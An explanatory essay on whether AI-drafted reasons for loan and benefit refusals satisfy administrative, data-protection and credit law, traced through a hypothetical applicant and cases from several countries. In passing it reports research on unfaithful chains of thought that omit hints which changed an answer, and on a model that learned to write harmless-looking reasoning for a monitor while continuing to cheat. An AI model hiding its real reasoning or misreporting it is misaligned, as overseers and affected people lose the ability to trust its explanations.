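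Article 12 of the EU AI Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising people in a crowd by their faces. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For a loan system, the article does not specifically mention the prompt, the model version or the retrieved documents, and it does not require reasons.

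Article 19 requires providers, broadly the companies that develop a system, to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. Other laws, particularly on data protection, may set a different period. Banks covered by EU rules on internal governance must keep the logs with the documents that financial services law already requires, so that law would probably determine how long Nora's log is kept.

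Both articles cover only logs under the organisation's own control. Nora's bank might have a copy of its request to the model but not the exact text that the supplier's system assembled from it. But the Act requires a provider to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and technical access it needs to comply. A bank that built its own loan system on a rented model could use this agreement to ask for better logs.

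None of these duties applied yet in early December 2026. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them a few days earlier. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit assessment, as the National Law Review notes. For AI in products that fall under Annex I, such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028. The official text is the more reliable source for these dates, since artificialintelligenceact.eu, an unofficial copy, has shown the old date for Article 19.

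If a system is on the market before the relevant date, the Act will apply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A bank that installed its loan system in November 2027 and never significantly changed its design might therefore never have to keep logs under the Act, whereas a benefits agency with the same system would have less than three years to comply.

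Companies also have little detailed guidance on what to log. AESIA, Spain's supervisory agency for AI, has published non-binding recommendations to fill the gap until technical standards are ready. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that most medium-sized companies have policies for keeping records but often can't prove that the policies cover a particular AI system or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs.

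### Too many records

A bank that kept everything could make Nora's review harder. Her file might run to hundreds of pages, and the bank could hide the forty-second confirmation by sending her all of them. To address this problem, Cobbe and colleagues say records should be relevant, accurate, proportionate and understandable to the people who will use them.

The bank can also save a lot of storage by not keeping a record of the network's activity. Suppose it stored the activity from Nora's assessment. With 48 layers, 4,000 numbers per layer and two bytes per number, each token would take up 384,000 bytes, and an application of 5,000 tokens would take up nearly two gigabytes. The text itself would take up about 20 kilobytes. If the supplier keeps the model and can run it repeatably, the bank needs to keep only the text, the settings and the version numbers, because the supplier can recompute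 the activity when a reviewer asks for it.

The links in a PROV record also let reviewers read only the parts they need. Nora could receive one page with the income figure the system used, the edition of the policy, and the time the employee spent on her case. An auditor could search 100,000 such records for confirmations that took less than a minute, or for cases where the employee never opened the application. More records improve the auditor's review, as long as the bank keeps them in a consistent form.

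If the bank alone decides what goes on Nora's page, it can leave out the forty seconds. A regulator could prevent this by specifying in advance what the page must contain and giving Nora's lawyer a right to request the records behind it.

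## Does public law ask for actual reasons or adequate ones?

Public law governs government bodies, so Nora could not rely on it against her bank. But suppose she applies to a public agency that lends money to people who need a car for work. A language model recommends a refusal and drafts the reasons, and an official signs the letter after forty seconds. If Nora goes to court, the judges could try to find out what produced the refusal, or ask only whether the reasons in the letter justify it. Courts in the United States, Britain and Canada usually consider only the letter, as long as the agency gave its reasons when it made the decision.

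### Reasons given at the time

American lawyers trace this rule to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). The managers of a company that owned water and gas utilities had bought 12,407 of its preferred shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, was considering plans to reorganise it. Under the latest plan, those shares would have given the managers more than 10% of the new company's common stock. The SEC accepted that they had acted honestly and paid a fair price, but ordered them to give up the shares for what they had paid plus 4% interest because it believed that courts had long forbidden people in positions of trust to trade in this way.

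The Supreme Court found that courts had not forbidden this. The SEC's lawyers then argued instead that managers who control a reorganisation can influence its timing and should not profit from it. The justices would not uphold the order on that ground because the SEC had not relied on it when making the order. An appeal court may uphold a lower court's judgment that reached the right result for the wrong reason, but Congress had left this decision to the SEC, and judges could not make it on the SEC's behalf. *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* points out that courts also regularly uphold laws on grounds that Congress never stated. Agencies therefore face a stricter rule than legislatures or lower courts.

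The SEC reconsidered the case and reached the same result, this time citing its experience with reorganisations. In 1947 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the new order, adding that an agency must state its grounds clearly enough that judges do not have to guess at them.

If the public agency's letter told Nora only that she did not meet its criteria, its lawyers could not later justify the refusal by citing her debts, however persuasive that explanation was. The agency could, however, refuse her again and give that explanation in the new letter. Neither Chenery decision depended on whether the commissioners sincerely held the reasons they gave.

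### Questioning the official

Nora might want to ask the official what he did in those forty seconds, but American courts normally prevent this. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Secretary of Agriculture had set the fees that stockyard agents could charge for selling livestock. The trial court let the agents' lawyers question him about how much of the record he had studied and what he had discussed with his staff. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the trial court should not have allowed this, because courts and agencies should respect each other's independence.

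In 1936, earlier in the same dispute, the Court had said that "the one who decides must hear". The official who signs Nora's letter therefore has to consider her case, but her lawyers usually cannot question him to find out whether he did.

### When reasoning is arbitrary

Courts can examine the stated reasons closely. The leading American case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). A federal rule would have required new cars to have either airbags or seat belts that fasten automatically. Manufacturers planned to fit automatic belts in nearly all their cars, and the road safety agency came to believe that many drivers would detach them, so it cancelled the rule. The Supreme Court held that the cancellation was arbitrary. If the belts would not work, the agency could have required airbags, but it had not explained why it rejected that option. It had also dismissed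 the belts too quickly, since an automatic belt protects the driver on every trip unless someone detaches it.

The Court said an agency's reasoning is arbitrary if the agency relies on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, ignores an important aspect of the problem, contradicts its own evidence, or gives an explanation too implausible to count as expertise. Ascher and Lewis, in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, connect these errors with familiar faults of language models. A model that can't process a long file may miss an important part of it, and a hallucinated fact may contradict the evidence.

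Judges can find most of these errors by comparing the reasons with the file, but that comparison won't reveal a forbidden factor that affected the decision if nobody mentioned it.

### A contrived reason

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) is the best-known case in which judges looked behind the stated reason. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. He said the Department of Justice wanted the data to help enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. The Census Bureau warned that the question would reduce the response rate of households with noncitizens by 5.1%.

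The Court first held that Ross's choice was reasonable on the evidence. He had weighed more complete data against the risk of fewer responses, and the law left that judgement to him. The Court set his decision aside anyway, because it did not believe the reason he gave.

Its main evidence was more than 12,000 pages of internal documents, which the government had agreed to add to the record. Ross had started work on the question about a week after taking office, with no hint that he was thinking of the Voting Rights Act. His policy director did not know why Ross wanted the question, and thought his own job was to "find the best rationale". Commerce officials tried and failed to get the Department of Homeland Security and an immigration office to request the data. Ross himself then contacted the Attorney General, and Commerce staff helped write the request that the Justice Department eventually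 sent. When the Census Bureau offered to discuss other ways to supply the data, the Justice Department declined.

The opinion keeps this exception narrow. A court may not reject an agency's stated reasons merely because the agency also had unstated ones. The court may inquire into an official's thinking only after a "strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior". Ross's case was different because the only reason he gave seemed contrived. The opinion argues that requiring agencies to explain themselves would have little point if courts accepted such reasons.

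Even this narrow exception divided the justices. According to Willamette University (2019), four justices joined Chief Justice Roberts in finding the decision reasonable, and the other four joined him in finding the reason contrived. Justice Alito objected that courts had no authority to ask whether Ross had given "his only reasons or his real reasons", as quoted in WRAL's *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question on Census in Doubt*. The government could in principle have tried again with better reasons, as the SEC had, but it dropped the citizenship question the following month.

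### Britain, Canada and Australia

The standard British test for adequate reasons comes from *South Bucks District Council v Porter*, a 2004 House of Lords decision. Mrs Porter, a Gypsy in poor health, lived in a caravan on protected land without planning permission. An inspector granted her permission because of her personal circumstances, and the council complained that he had not explained his decision properly. The Lords disagreed. They held that reasons can be short, but must let the reader understand why the decision-maker reached the result and how he resolved the main points in dispute. The reasons must not leave a substantial doubt about whether he made a legal error. A challenger must also show that defects in the reasons caused real harm.

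British courts limit later additions too. In *R v Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov*, a family said they had left Greece because relatives were harassing them. The council refused to house them and wrote that it was not satisfied that the harassment had happened. After they sued, a housing officer gave the court a different reason, that they could reasonably have stayed in Greece even if they had been harassed. The Court of Appeal held in 1995 that an official may clarify the original reasons, for example by correcting a slip, but normally may not replace them.

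Canada's Supreme Court took a similar position in *Canada v Vavilov* in 2019. Alexander Vavilov was born in Toronto to Russian spies living under false identities. An official cancelled his citizenship under an exception for the children of diplomats and other employees of foreign governments. The Court found this unreasonable because the official had not dealt with strong arguments that the exception covered only parents with diplomatic immunity. Where the law requires reasons, the decision-maker has to justify the result, not just reach one that someone could justify. The reasons must be more thorough when the consequences for the person are severe. Judges may read the reasons together with the file, but they should not write better ones themselves.

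Australian courts are more willing to ask what happened in an official's mind. In *Tickner v Chapman*, the case about a minister who relied on a summary, Justice Kiefel required him to know what people had told him and, as Pasquale emphasises, to "appreciate who is making" the arguments. Pasquale also mentions *Carrascalao v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection*, in which the material ran to more than 700 pages. The minister had spent at most 43 minutes in total on two men's cases before cancelling their visas. In 2017 the Federal Court inferred that he could not have considered the cases properly, and it set the cancellations aside without needing to find that his stated reasons were insincere.

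The same concern with mental activity can work against the citizen. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation*, an officer entered information into a computer template, which produced a letter offering to settle a tax debt for about A$839,000, including interest. Pintarich paid, but the tax office later said the letter was a mistake and he still owed interest. In 2018, a majority of the Federal Court agreed with the tax office, holding that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it, and that nobody had reached a conclusion to waive the interest. Justice Kerr dissented because he thought the law should recognise that agencies increasingly make decisions without a human mental process.

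*Struggling to Combat the Code* (Sinclair, 2025) treats it as an open question whether administrative decisions require human cognition. If Australian courts applied the Pintarich majority's view to a fully automated refusal, an agency might argue that Nora had no decision to challenge. Some Australian statutes avoid this problem by treating a computer's decision as an official's.

### How the five forms would fare

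Courts in these countries usually ask whether the agency gave its reasons when it made the decision, whether those reasons address the main points of the case, and whether the record supports them. They ask about the agency's real motives if there is evidence of pretext, or if the law makes motive itself important, as in many discrimination cases.

A chain of thought could pass the usual test because the model writes it before the official signs the letter, and it becomes the agency's own statement of reasons if he adopts it. A court would then check it against Nora's file. The court would not normally ask whether the text describes the model's computation, although experiments that plant hints in prompts show that a chain of thought often omits the hint that changed the answer.

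An explanation that the agency requests from the model after Nora sues would have little value. The housing officer in Ermakov could at least claim to remember his decision, but a language model has no such memory. It would write a new text from whatever the agency gave it, possibly including the refusal it was supposed to justify.

Accurate citations help show that the record supports the reasons, and an invented one can invalidate the decision, as happened to the customs commissioner in Mumbai. But the agency also has to connect the facts with its choice. If Nora argued that illness caused her missed payments and the letter cited the payments without addressing that argument, the refusal would be vulnerable under both South Bucks and State Farm.

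A rule trace works best when the law leaves the official no choice, for example if it sets a fixed income limit for the loans. The trace then shows exactly how the agency got from the facts to the result. If the law gives the official discretion, the same trace may help Nora instead, by showing that the official let a program decide. She might be able to challenge the decision on that ground in Britain or Australia, but Pasquale notes that American law has no equivalent doctrine.

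Provenance records can prove when the agency wrote its reasons and what material the official had, though they don't contain the reasons themselves. They may also reveal a pretext. If the log showed that the official decided to refuse Nora and then told the model to find grounds, her case would resemble the census case. The forty seconds would probably matter more in Australia, after Carrascalao, than in the United States. An American court might see the log as another way to probe the official's mind, though reading a time stamp is much less intrusive than questioning him at a trial.

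A mechanistic explanation would be difficult to use as the statement of reasons, because engineers would normally produce it after the decision and few applicants could understand it. Sinclair asks whether source code and training data could satisfy a duty to give reasons. Under South Bucks they probably could not, because the reader must be able to understand why the decision went the way it did. A court is more likely to use evidence from inside the model in a discrimination case, where the question is whether a particular factor affected the result.

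### Must the model's explanation be true?

Some lawyers want a stricter rule for reasons that come from a model. They discussed the question on *Notice & Comment*, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, in a symposium on AI and the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 law under which American courts review most agency decisions.

Ping's *Iterative Reasoning, Arbitrary Results* sets three conditions for a government AI tool. Its decisions must use the evidence accurately and be no more biased than an official's. Its explanations must be detailed enough that a person or another model could, at least in theory, reproduce the result. They must also match the process the model actually followed. Ping bases this last condition on *Chenery*, which generally bars agencies from defending a decision with reasons they thought of afterwards.

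*Chenery* doesn't quite support that condition. The SEC lost because its lawyers offered a new reason in court, not because the commissioners had misdescribed their thinking. If a model settles on a refusal and then composes an argument for it, the argument is still timely under *Chenery* because it comes before the official signs. *Department of Commerce* supports Ping better because the Court demanded "genuine justifications", but only after finding strong evidence of pretext.

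Ping's condition makes more sense as a standard for buying software, because people tend to trust automated systems too much. Ping also cites research in which chain-of-thought prompting reduced hallucinations but hid some of the usual signs of those that remained, partly by raising the model's confidence at each step. Ping concludes that the method is too immature to solve the government's problem.

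Ascher and Lewis focus on the agency instead. They discuss a plan by the U.S. DOGE Service, a government cost-cutting body, to use AI to help rescind half of all federal regulations. The service claimed this would save 93% of the working time. The plan allowed 12 minutes for a person to review each AI-written proposal and a hundredth of a second for each public comment.

Ascher and Lewis argue that an agency working like this must first justify its choice of tool. American courts already require agencies that rely on mathematical models to explain their assumptions and methods and to defend them if challenged. An agency that uses a language model should similarly explain how it chose and prompted the model, how it checked the outputs and why it considers them reliable. Nora's lawyers could test that explanation without asking what anyone was thinking.

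Ascher and Lewis also argue that officials must deliberate themselves. The APA requires agencies to consider public submissions before making rules, and a federal appeals court has warned that officials may breach this duty if they rely on badly skewed staff summaries. A model's summary could be skewed too. But Morgan makes the duty hard to enforce, since an agency that produces a sensible final text can usually keep its officials from having to testify. Ascher and Lewis call their analysis provisional and accept that agencies may not leave so much to a model.

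Jones and Ünel, in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, think a court is unlikely to examine how an agency used AI if, in the final rule, the agency weighs the evidence, answers the significant comments and explains its decision coherently. The exception is when something else suggests that the agency relied on AI too heavily. If the rule fails those tests, the court will strike it down whoever wrote it. Agencies already pay contractors to read and summarise comments, and often settle most of a rule before the public sees it. Even so, Jones and Ünel warn that the use of AI may lead a judge who already distrusts the agency's reasons to rule against it. They think an agency is safer if it asks the model for several options, with their advantages and disadvantages, and then chooses one itself.

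This seems the most accurate of the three accounts for predicting what American courts will do. It fits *Morgan* and the narrow exception in *Department of Commerce*, but it fits less well where an agency makes thousands of individual decisions. A new regulation attracts companies and campaign groups that can pay experts to find its flaws. Nora has nobody to read her letter that carefully, and she may never learn that a model wrote it.

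### A duty to check the tool

British law may offer a way to examine an AI system without requiring a true account of each output. In a lecture, Sales (2025), a judge of the UK Supreme Court, discussed where judicial review is suited to government use of AI and where it is not yet suited. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, proposes using an existing duty from a case about schools.

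In 1976 a newly elected council in Tameside, England, decided to keep its grammar schools, which select pupils by ability, and to drop the previous council's plan to replace them. Teachers were threatening not to cooperate with selection, so the education minister doubted that the council could finish it before the new school year and ordered the council to carry out the old plan. In the House of Lords, Lord Diplock asked whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. He concluded that the minister had not informed himself adequately, because he knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could manage without them.

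Huq argues that if AI materially influences a decision, an official's inquiries should cover the system as well as the facts of the case. The official would need to know whether the system suits the task and how reliable it is, and should inquire further the more he relies on it. This matters most for decisions that a person signs, like Nora's, because UK data protection law's special safeguards cover only significant decisions that are solely automated. Before relying on the model, Nora's agency would have to ask whether anyone had tested it on people who missed payments through illness.

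The High Court explained the limits of this duty in a case about where to rebury King Richard III. The public authority has the main say in what to investigate, and a judge will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information, not merely because further inquiries would have been sensible. The legal scholar Paul Craig questions whether this standard is strict enough for AI and suggests closer review where AI threatens fundamental rights. Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate, because an authority that relies heavily on a system can't decide rationally without knowing how well it works.

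Huq's reply is convincing when an agency has done no checks, but less convincing when its checks were poor. Suppose the agency read the supplier's brochure, which advertised 95% accuracy, and asked nothing more. A judge might find that sensible officials would have asked for the results for people who had been ill, but still conclude that the agency had done just enough. Craig's standard would let the judge go further.

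An agency with good test results could fulfil this duty without meeting Ping's condition, but it would still have to give Nora reasons for her own refusal.

### Can a court presume a model's good faith?

American courts generally presume that officials have done their duty until someone produces good evidence that they have not. The grounds for this presumption apply poorly to a model that drafts officials' reasons. Courts hesitate to investigate an official's motives because that would intrude on another branch of government, but testing a program intrudes far less. A model also doesn't face the discipline or prosecution that an official risks by lying about his reasons. A court that knew of the experiments with planted hints would have little reason to presume that a model's explanations were complete.

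A larger gap in the doctrine of pretext is that it may not cover an official who is honestly mistaken about why his software recommended a refusal. American courts developed the exception for people who conceal their reasons. Suppose the model recommended refusing Nora mainly because of her postcode, but its explanation mentioned only her debts, and the official sincerely believed what he signed. Nobody acted in bad faith, yet the stated reason may have had as little to do with the result as the Voting Rights Act had with the census question.

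Nora would also struggle to prove the mistake. Her best evidence would come from rerunning her application with a different postcode, but American courts normally review a decision on the record the agency had at the time. To add evidence to that record, she would first need a strong showing of improper behaviour, and the rerun might be her only way to make one. The duty that Ascher and Lewis describe would help her. If the agency had to include its tests of the model in the record, she could challenge the refusal for relying on a badly tested tool, without accusing anyone of dishonesty.

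One objection to any special rule for models is that people misreport their reasons too. In a 1977 study, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly preferred the pair on the far right. None of them mentioned its position when asked to explain their choice. In other experiments, patients whose brain hemispheres had been surgically separated confidently explained actions started by the hemisphere that does not control speech. If courts accept reasons from officials who may not know their own motives, it can seem unfair to demand more from a model.

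Barez and colleagues give three replies. One is that investigators can check what people say in important matters against other evidence, such as official documents, while users often accept a chain of thought without checking it. The census case supports this, since internal documents exposed Ross's explanation as a pretext. But this reply criticizes how people use models, and an agency could correct that problem by keeping better records and testing the reasoning.

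They also argue that people are not normally trained to separate their thoughts from their words, whereas developers can train a model to do this, even by accident. When Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI rewarded a model for reasoning that looked harmless to a monitor, the model learned to write harmless-looking text while it continued to cheat. The difference between people and models is smaller in government than in ordinary life, because officials and lawyers do learn to write respectable reasons for decisions that someone else has already made, and Ross's policy director regarded that as his job.

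Their remaining reply is that researchers are allowed to inspect a network's activity but not a person's thoughts. However, being allowed to inspect the activity doesn't mean they can interpret it. A more practical difference is that an agency can rerun Nora's application through the model with one detail changed. It can't do this with the official, because he would remember her file.

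## What must a person refused by an automated system be told?

Nora would have to rely on laws about automated decisions and consumer credit, because the rules on public decisions would not help her against a private bank. In the European Union, she could ask how the bank's system used her data. In the United States, the bank would have to give her its main reasons for refusing her. These laws differ in whether the explanation must accurately describe the computation, be easy to understand, or help her challenge the refusal.

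### A phone contract for €10 a month

In the leading European case, a mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman known as CK a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her a poor risk. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) decided in February 2025 what those words mean.

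The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) describes CK's long effort to get an answer. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain itself. The agency went to court, claimed trade secrecy and lost in 2019. It had told CK little more than that it gave certain social and demographic data equal weight. The agency gave her nothing further, but Vienna's city council, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had done enough, so CK sued again.

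The Vienna court suspected that the agency's account was false, because the score the agency had sent CK showed very good credit. A court-appointed expert listed what the agency should disclose: CK's data, the formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of the scores that the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check this information.

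The CJEU held that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must show her which of her data the agency used. It must also be concise and easy to understand, so a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough on its own. The complexity of a system does not excuse a company from explaining it. The judges added that the Vienna court might accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result.

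The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation must be faithful. If the agency had used one profile to assess CK and described another to her, it would have to explain the difference. The Vienna court had also asked whether CK must receive enough information to verify that the decision rested on what the agency told her. The CJEU did not go that far, but pointed out that she has a separate right to see her personal data and check that they are correct. She could use that right to discover that the agency had the wrong address for her, but not that it had given a false account of how it used the address.

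A data protection authority or a court may be able to check the account. If a company believes a full answer would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the protected information to one of these bodies, which decides how much the applicant may see. The CJEU rejected an Austrian law that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at risk, because the authority or court has to weigh the interests in each case. This procedure suits an agency that owns its formula, but Nora's bank would need its supplier's help because it rents its model and has no weights to hand over.

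### Which decisions the European rules cover

CK's right applies to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. Nora's bank might argue that its employee made the decision by confirming it. But European data protection authorities say in their guidelines that a token gesture by a person does not exempt a decision from the rule, and a confirmation that took forty seconds looks like one.

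In December 2023, the CJEU had already ruled out another way to avoid explaining a refusal, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score, and SCHUFA argued that only the bank had made a decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender, in the words Górski quotes, "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the duty to explain would fall only on the lender, which did not know how the agency had calculated the score.

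National courts had disagreed about how specific the explanation must be. Górski reports that an appeal court in Amsterdam only required a company to disclose the weights it used across all cases. The Advocate General, who advises the CJEU, wanted reasons for the individual result as well in the SCHUFA case. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* is closer to the Advocate General's view, since it requires an explanation of both the result and the mechanism.

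Consumer credit has its own rule. Under Article 18(8) of the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, a borrower can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effects on the decision. She can also give her own view and ask the lender to review the result. These rights apply whenever the assessment involves automated processing, so the bank could not avoid them by pointing to the forty seconds its employee spent on the case. EU countries were due to apply the directive from 20 November 2026. Górski complains that "logic" could mean anything from a notice that the bank used AI to a page of formulas. Because the GDPR uses much the same word, the CJEU's ruling will probably narrow this range by excluding both extremes.

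Article 86 of the AI Act gives people affected by certain high-risk systems a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers the same credit systems as the Act's logging duties, which do not apply to those systems until December 2027. Górski argues that Article 86 will not apply to credit scoring at all, because it excludes cases where other EU law already provides the right. That may go too far, since the exclusion applies only "to the extent" that another law provides the same right. The directive requires an account of the processing and the assessment, but does not specifically mention the system's role in the procedure. Nora might still need Article 86 to learn that an employee could have overruled the model and decided not to after forty seconds.

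Since February 2026, Article 22C of Britain's revised version of the GDPR has required organisations that make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement to give people information about those decisions. They must also let people comment on a decision, contest it and obtain human intervention. The article does not specify how detailed or how faithful the information must be. British courts may take *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* into account when interpreting the rest of the British law, but do not have to follow it.

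### The American rule

American law required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit long before they used neural networks. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must give the main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The lender cannot simply say that she failed to meet its internal standards or did not reach a qualifying score.

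Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on this duty, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender may not leave out a main reason, such as the age of a car in the commentary's example, even if the applicant will not see what it has to do with repaying a loan. Naming the source of the information is not enough. If Nora's bank refused her because of the missed payments in her credit report, it would have to mention the payments as well as the report.

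This is the clearest faithfulness requirement in any of these laws, but the lender has to explain very little. It need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. The commentary does not require a specific number of reasons, but describes more than four as unlikely to help.

If a lender combines a scoring system with human judgement, the reasons must come from the stage that the applicant failed. Nora failed at the model's stage, so her bank could not base its letter on what the employee noticed in the file. The commentary was written for lenders that either add up scored factors or have a person review the record, and a lender whose language model reads the whole application does neither. The reasons must still be accurate, and a bank that copied them from the model's chain of thought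 would risk breaching that requirement, because chains of thought often omit something that changed the answer.

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB told lenders that they must give specific reasons for a refusal even if their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons easily. In a later circular, it warned lenders not to pick a reason from the standard form if it was not the real one. The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 (*Withdrawn Guidance*). The circulars only interpreted the regulation, so lenders must still follow the regulation itself.

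The bureau changed Regulation B in a 2026 rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, which has applied since 21 July. The rule's summary does not list the duty to give reasons among the changes. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* explains that the rule removes the "effects test", which let people challenge a lending practice for disadvantaging a protected group, whatever the lender intended. A lender could therefore truthfully tell Nora in a letter that her postcode counted against her, but she could not use Regulation B to challenge the use of her postcode merely because it harmed one ethnic group more than others.

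Some states are adding duties. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from 1 January 2027 banks in Colorado must disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers. They must also show customers who are refused a loan all the data the AI used, and give them a way to correct mistakes. *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Colorado's Department of Law has since adopted rules that extend to loan servicing and debt collection. If the bank's model had used the wrong income for Nora, this law would help her more than a list of reasons.

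### Two explanations of one score

A lender that wants to obey these laws has two common technical methods to choose from. A simple score shows how they work:

score = 2 × income in thousands of euros − 30 × missed payments + 5 × years at address

The lender approves anyone who scores at least 100. An applicant who earns €40,000, has missed one payment and has lived at the same address for four years scores 80 − 30 + 20 = 70.

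Feature attribution gives each factor a share of the result, measured from a starting point such as another applicant. The table shows how many points the refused applicant gains or loses on each factor compared with two approved applicants.

| Factor | Compared with €60,000, no missed payments, 6 years | Compared with €42,000, no missed payments, 8 years |
|---|---|---|
| Income | −40 | −4 |
| Missed payment | −30 | −30 |
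| Years at address | −10 | −20 |
| Total | −80 | −54 |

Income is the main reason for the refusal when the applicant is compared with the first person, who scores 150, but the missed payment is the main reason when the comparison is with the second, who scores 124. Both columns are correct, and the formula and the applicant are the same in each.

SHAP, a widely used attribution method, would produce the same figures for these comparisons. When factors interact, as they do in a neural network, SHAP adds them one at a time in every possible order and averages the effect of each. In practice it usually compares the applicant with a sample of people instead of one person, so someone has to choose the sample.

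The CFPB's commentary leaves this choice to the lender, which may compare the applicant with the average applicant or with those who only just passed. Suppose the average applicant resembles the first person in the table, while those who only just passed earn €45,000, have missed no payments and have lived at their address for two years, which gives a score of exactly 100. Income then ranks first under one comparison and the missed payment under the other. This lender could avoid the problem by listing all three factors, but if a lender scores a hundred factors and names only four, its choice of comparison may determine which four the applicant learns about.

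A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the decision. The applicant is 30 points short and would have been accepted with €15,000 more income, no missed payment, or six more years at the same address. This kind of explanation needs no comparison group, and anyone who can run the system can test it. The CJEU suggested that such information might be enough for CK.

Nora's bank could find counterfactuals by rerunning changed versions of her application, many times each because the model's answers can vary.

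A true counterfactual can leave out a factor that counted heavily against the applicant. Suppose the score also deducted 30 points from anyone who mentioned their religion, and the applicant had done so. She would then have 40 points, and the lender could truthfully tell her that €30,000 more income would have got her the loan. Leaving out her religion would have brought her within 30 points of the loan, but the lender would have no reason to tell her that. To expose the deduction, the law would have to require the lender to report every factor with a large effect, as Regulation B does for main reasons, or someone else would have to test for it.

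Neither method explains why a missed payment should lower the score by 30 points, or why illness makes no difference. Górski demands justification to fill this gap.

### What lawyers make of these methods

Lawyers are not convinced that either method satisfies the GDPR. For *The explanation dialogues* (2025), State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues showed legal experts several explanations of an automated credit decision. These included SHAP values and contrastive explanations, which describe a similar applicant who received a different result. Nine experts completed a questionnaire, and the researchers held six follow-up interviews.

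The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. Their views on legality were mixed, and State and colleagues could not conclude that any of the methods complies with the GDPR. The experts cared most about how far an explanation would let someone exercise their rights. The discussion also raised a conflict of interest, since the lender usually chooses the explanation and the applicant may want to use it against the lender.

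Nine people chosen for their expertise cannot represent the legal profession, and the researchers designed the study while the AI Act was still a draft. The experts also judged the explanations before the CJEU ruled in CK's case. The ruling might have made them more favourable to contrastive explanations, but it would not have made a chart of SHAP values easier to read.

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, reached a more favourable view of SHAP. They scored ten methods for explaining black boxes on seven properties, from 1 to 5, and a lawyer on the team decided which properties each article of the AI Act requires. For Article 86, a method's overall score is

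(faithfulness + robustness + simplicity) ÷ 3

where robustness means that small changes to the input do not produce a different explanation. On a scale from 0 to 1, SHAP received 1.0 for faithfulness, 0.8 for robustness and 0.6 for simplicity, an average of 0.8. Anchors, which produces short if-then rules, came second with 0.68, and RuleSHAP, which turns SHAP values into rules, scored 0.67.

DiCE, which generates counterfactuals, also scores 0.67 by the same formula. It is weak on robustness because it may suggest different changes each time it runs. In the loan example, it might recommend a higher income on one run and a clean payment record on the next. Both suggestions would be true, so the variation is less serious than the score implies, but two people with identical files might receive different letters.

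These scores are opinions that ChatGPT first proposed and the team then revised, changing every one after reading the literature. Changing the legal weights by up to 0.2 did not affect how the methods ranked, but the team did not vary the scores in the same way or test whether anyone could use the explanations. SHAP's perfect score for faithfulness also does not account for the choice of comparison group, even though changing that group reversed the main reason in the loan example. Sovrano and colleagues say that a high score does not prove compliance. They suggest using SHAP for the technical evidence and something simpler for the people affected. Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues were less optimistic in 2024, concluding that different European laws require different properties in an explanation and that existing methods do not fully provide them, especially correctness.

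### True reasons that do not help

An explanation can also be true and easy to read but useless to the person who acts on it. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives the example of a family that applies for public housing in the United States. The family has assets above the $100,000 limit and owns a home it could live in. Either fact is enough to exclude the family. The explanation generated by the language model Gemma-4-12B gives only the excess assets as the reason. If the family spends down its assets and reapplies, the agency will refuse it again because of the home.

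This problem arises when several rules each require a refusal. The advice can then work only if it names at least one changeable fact from every reason for the refusal. A simple score does not create the problem in the same way, because extra income can make up for a missed payment. Many lenders combine a score with rules of this kind. If the lender in the loan example also refused everyone who had missed a payment in the past year, the applicant would still not get the loan with €15,000 more income, even though it would bring her to 100 points.

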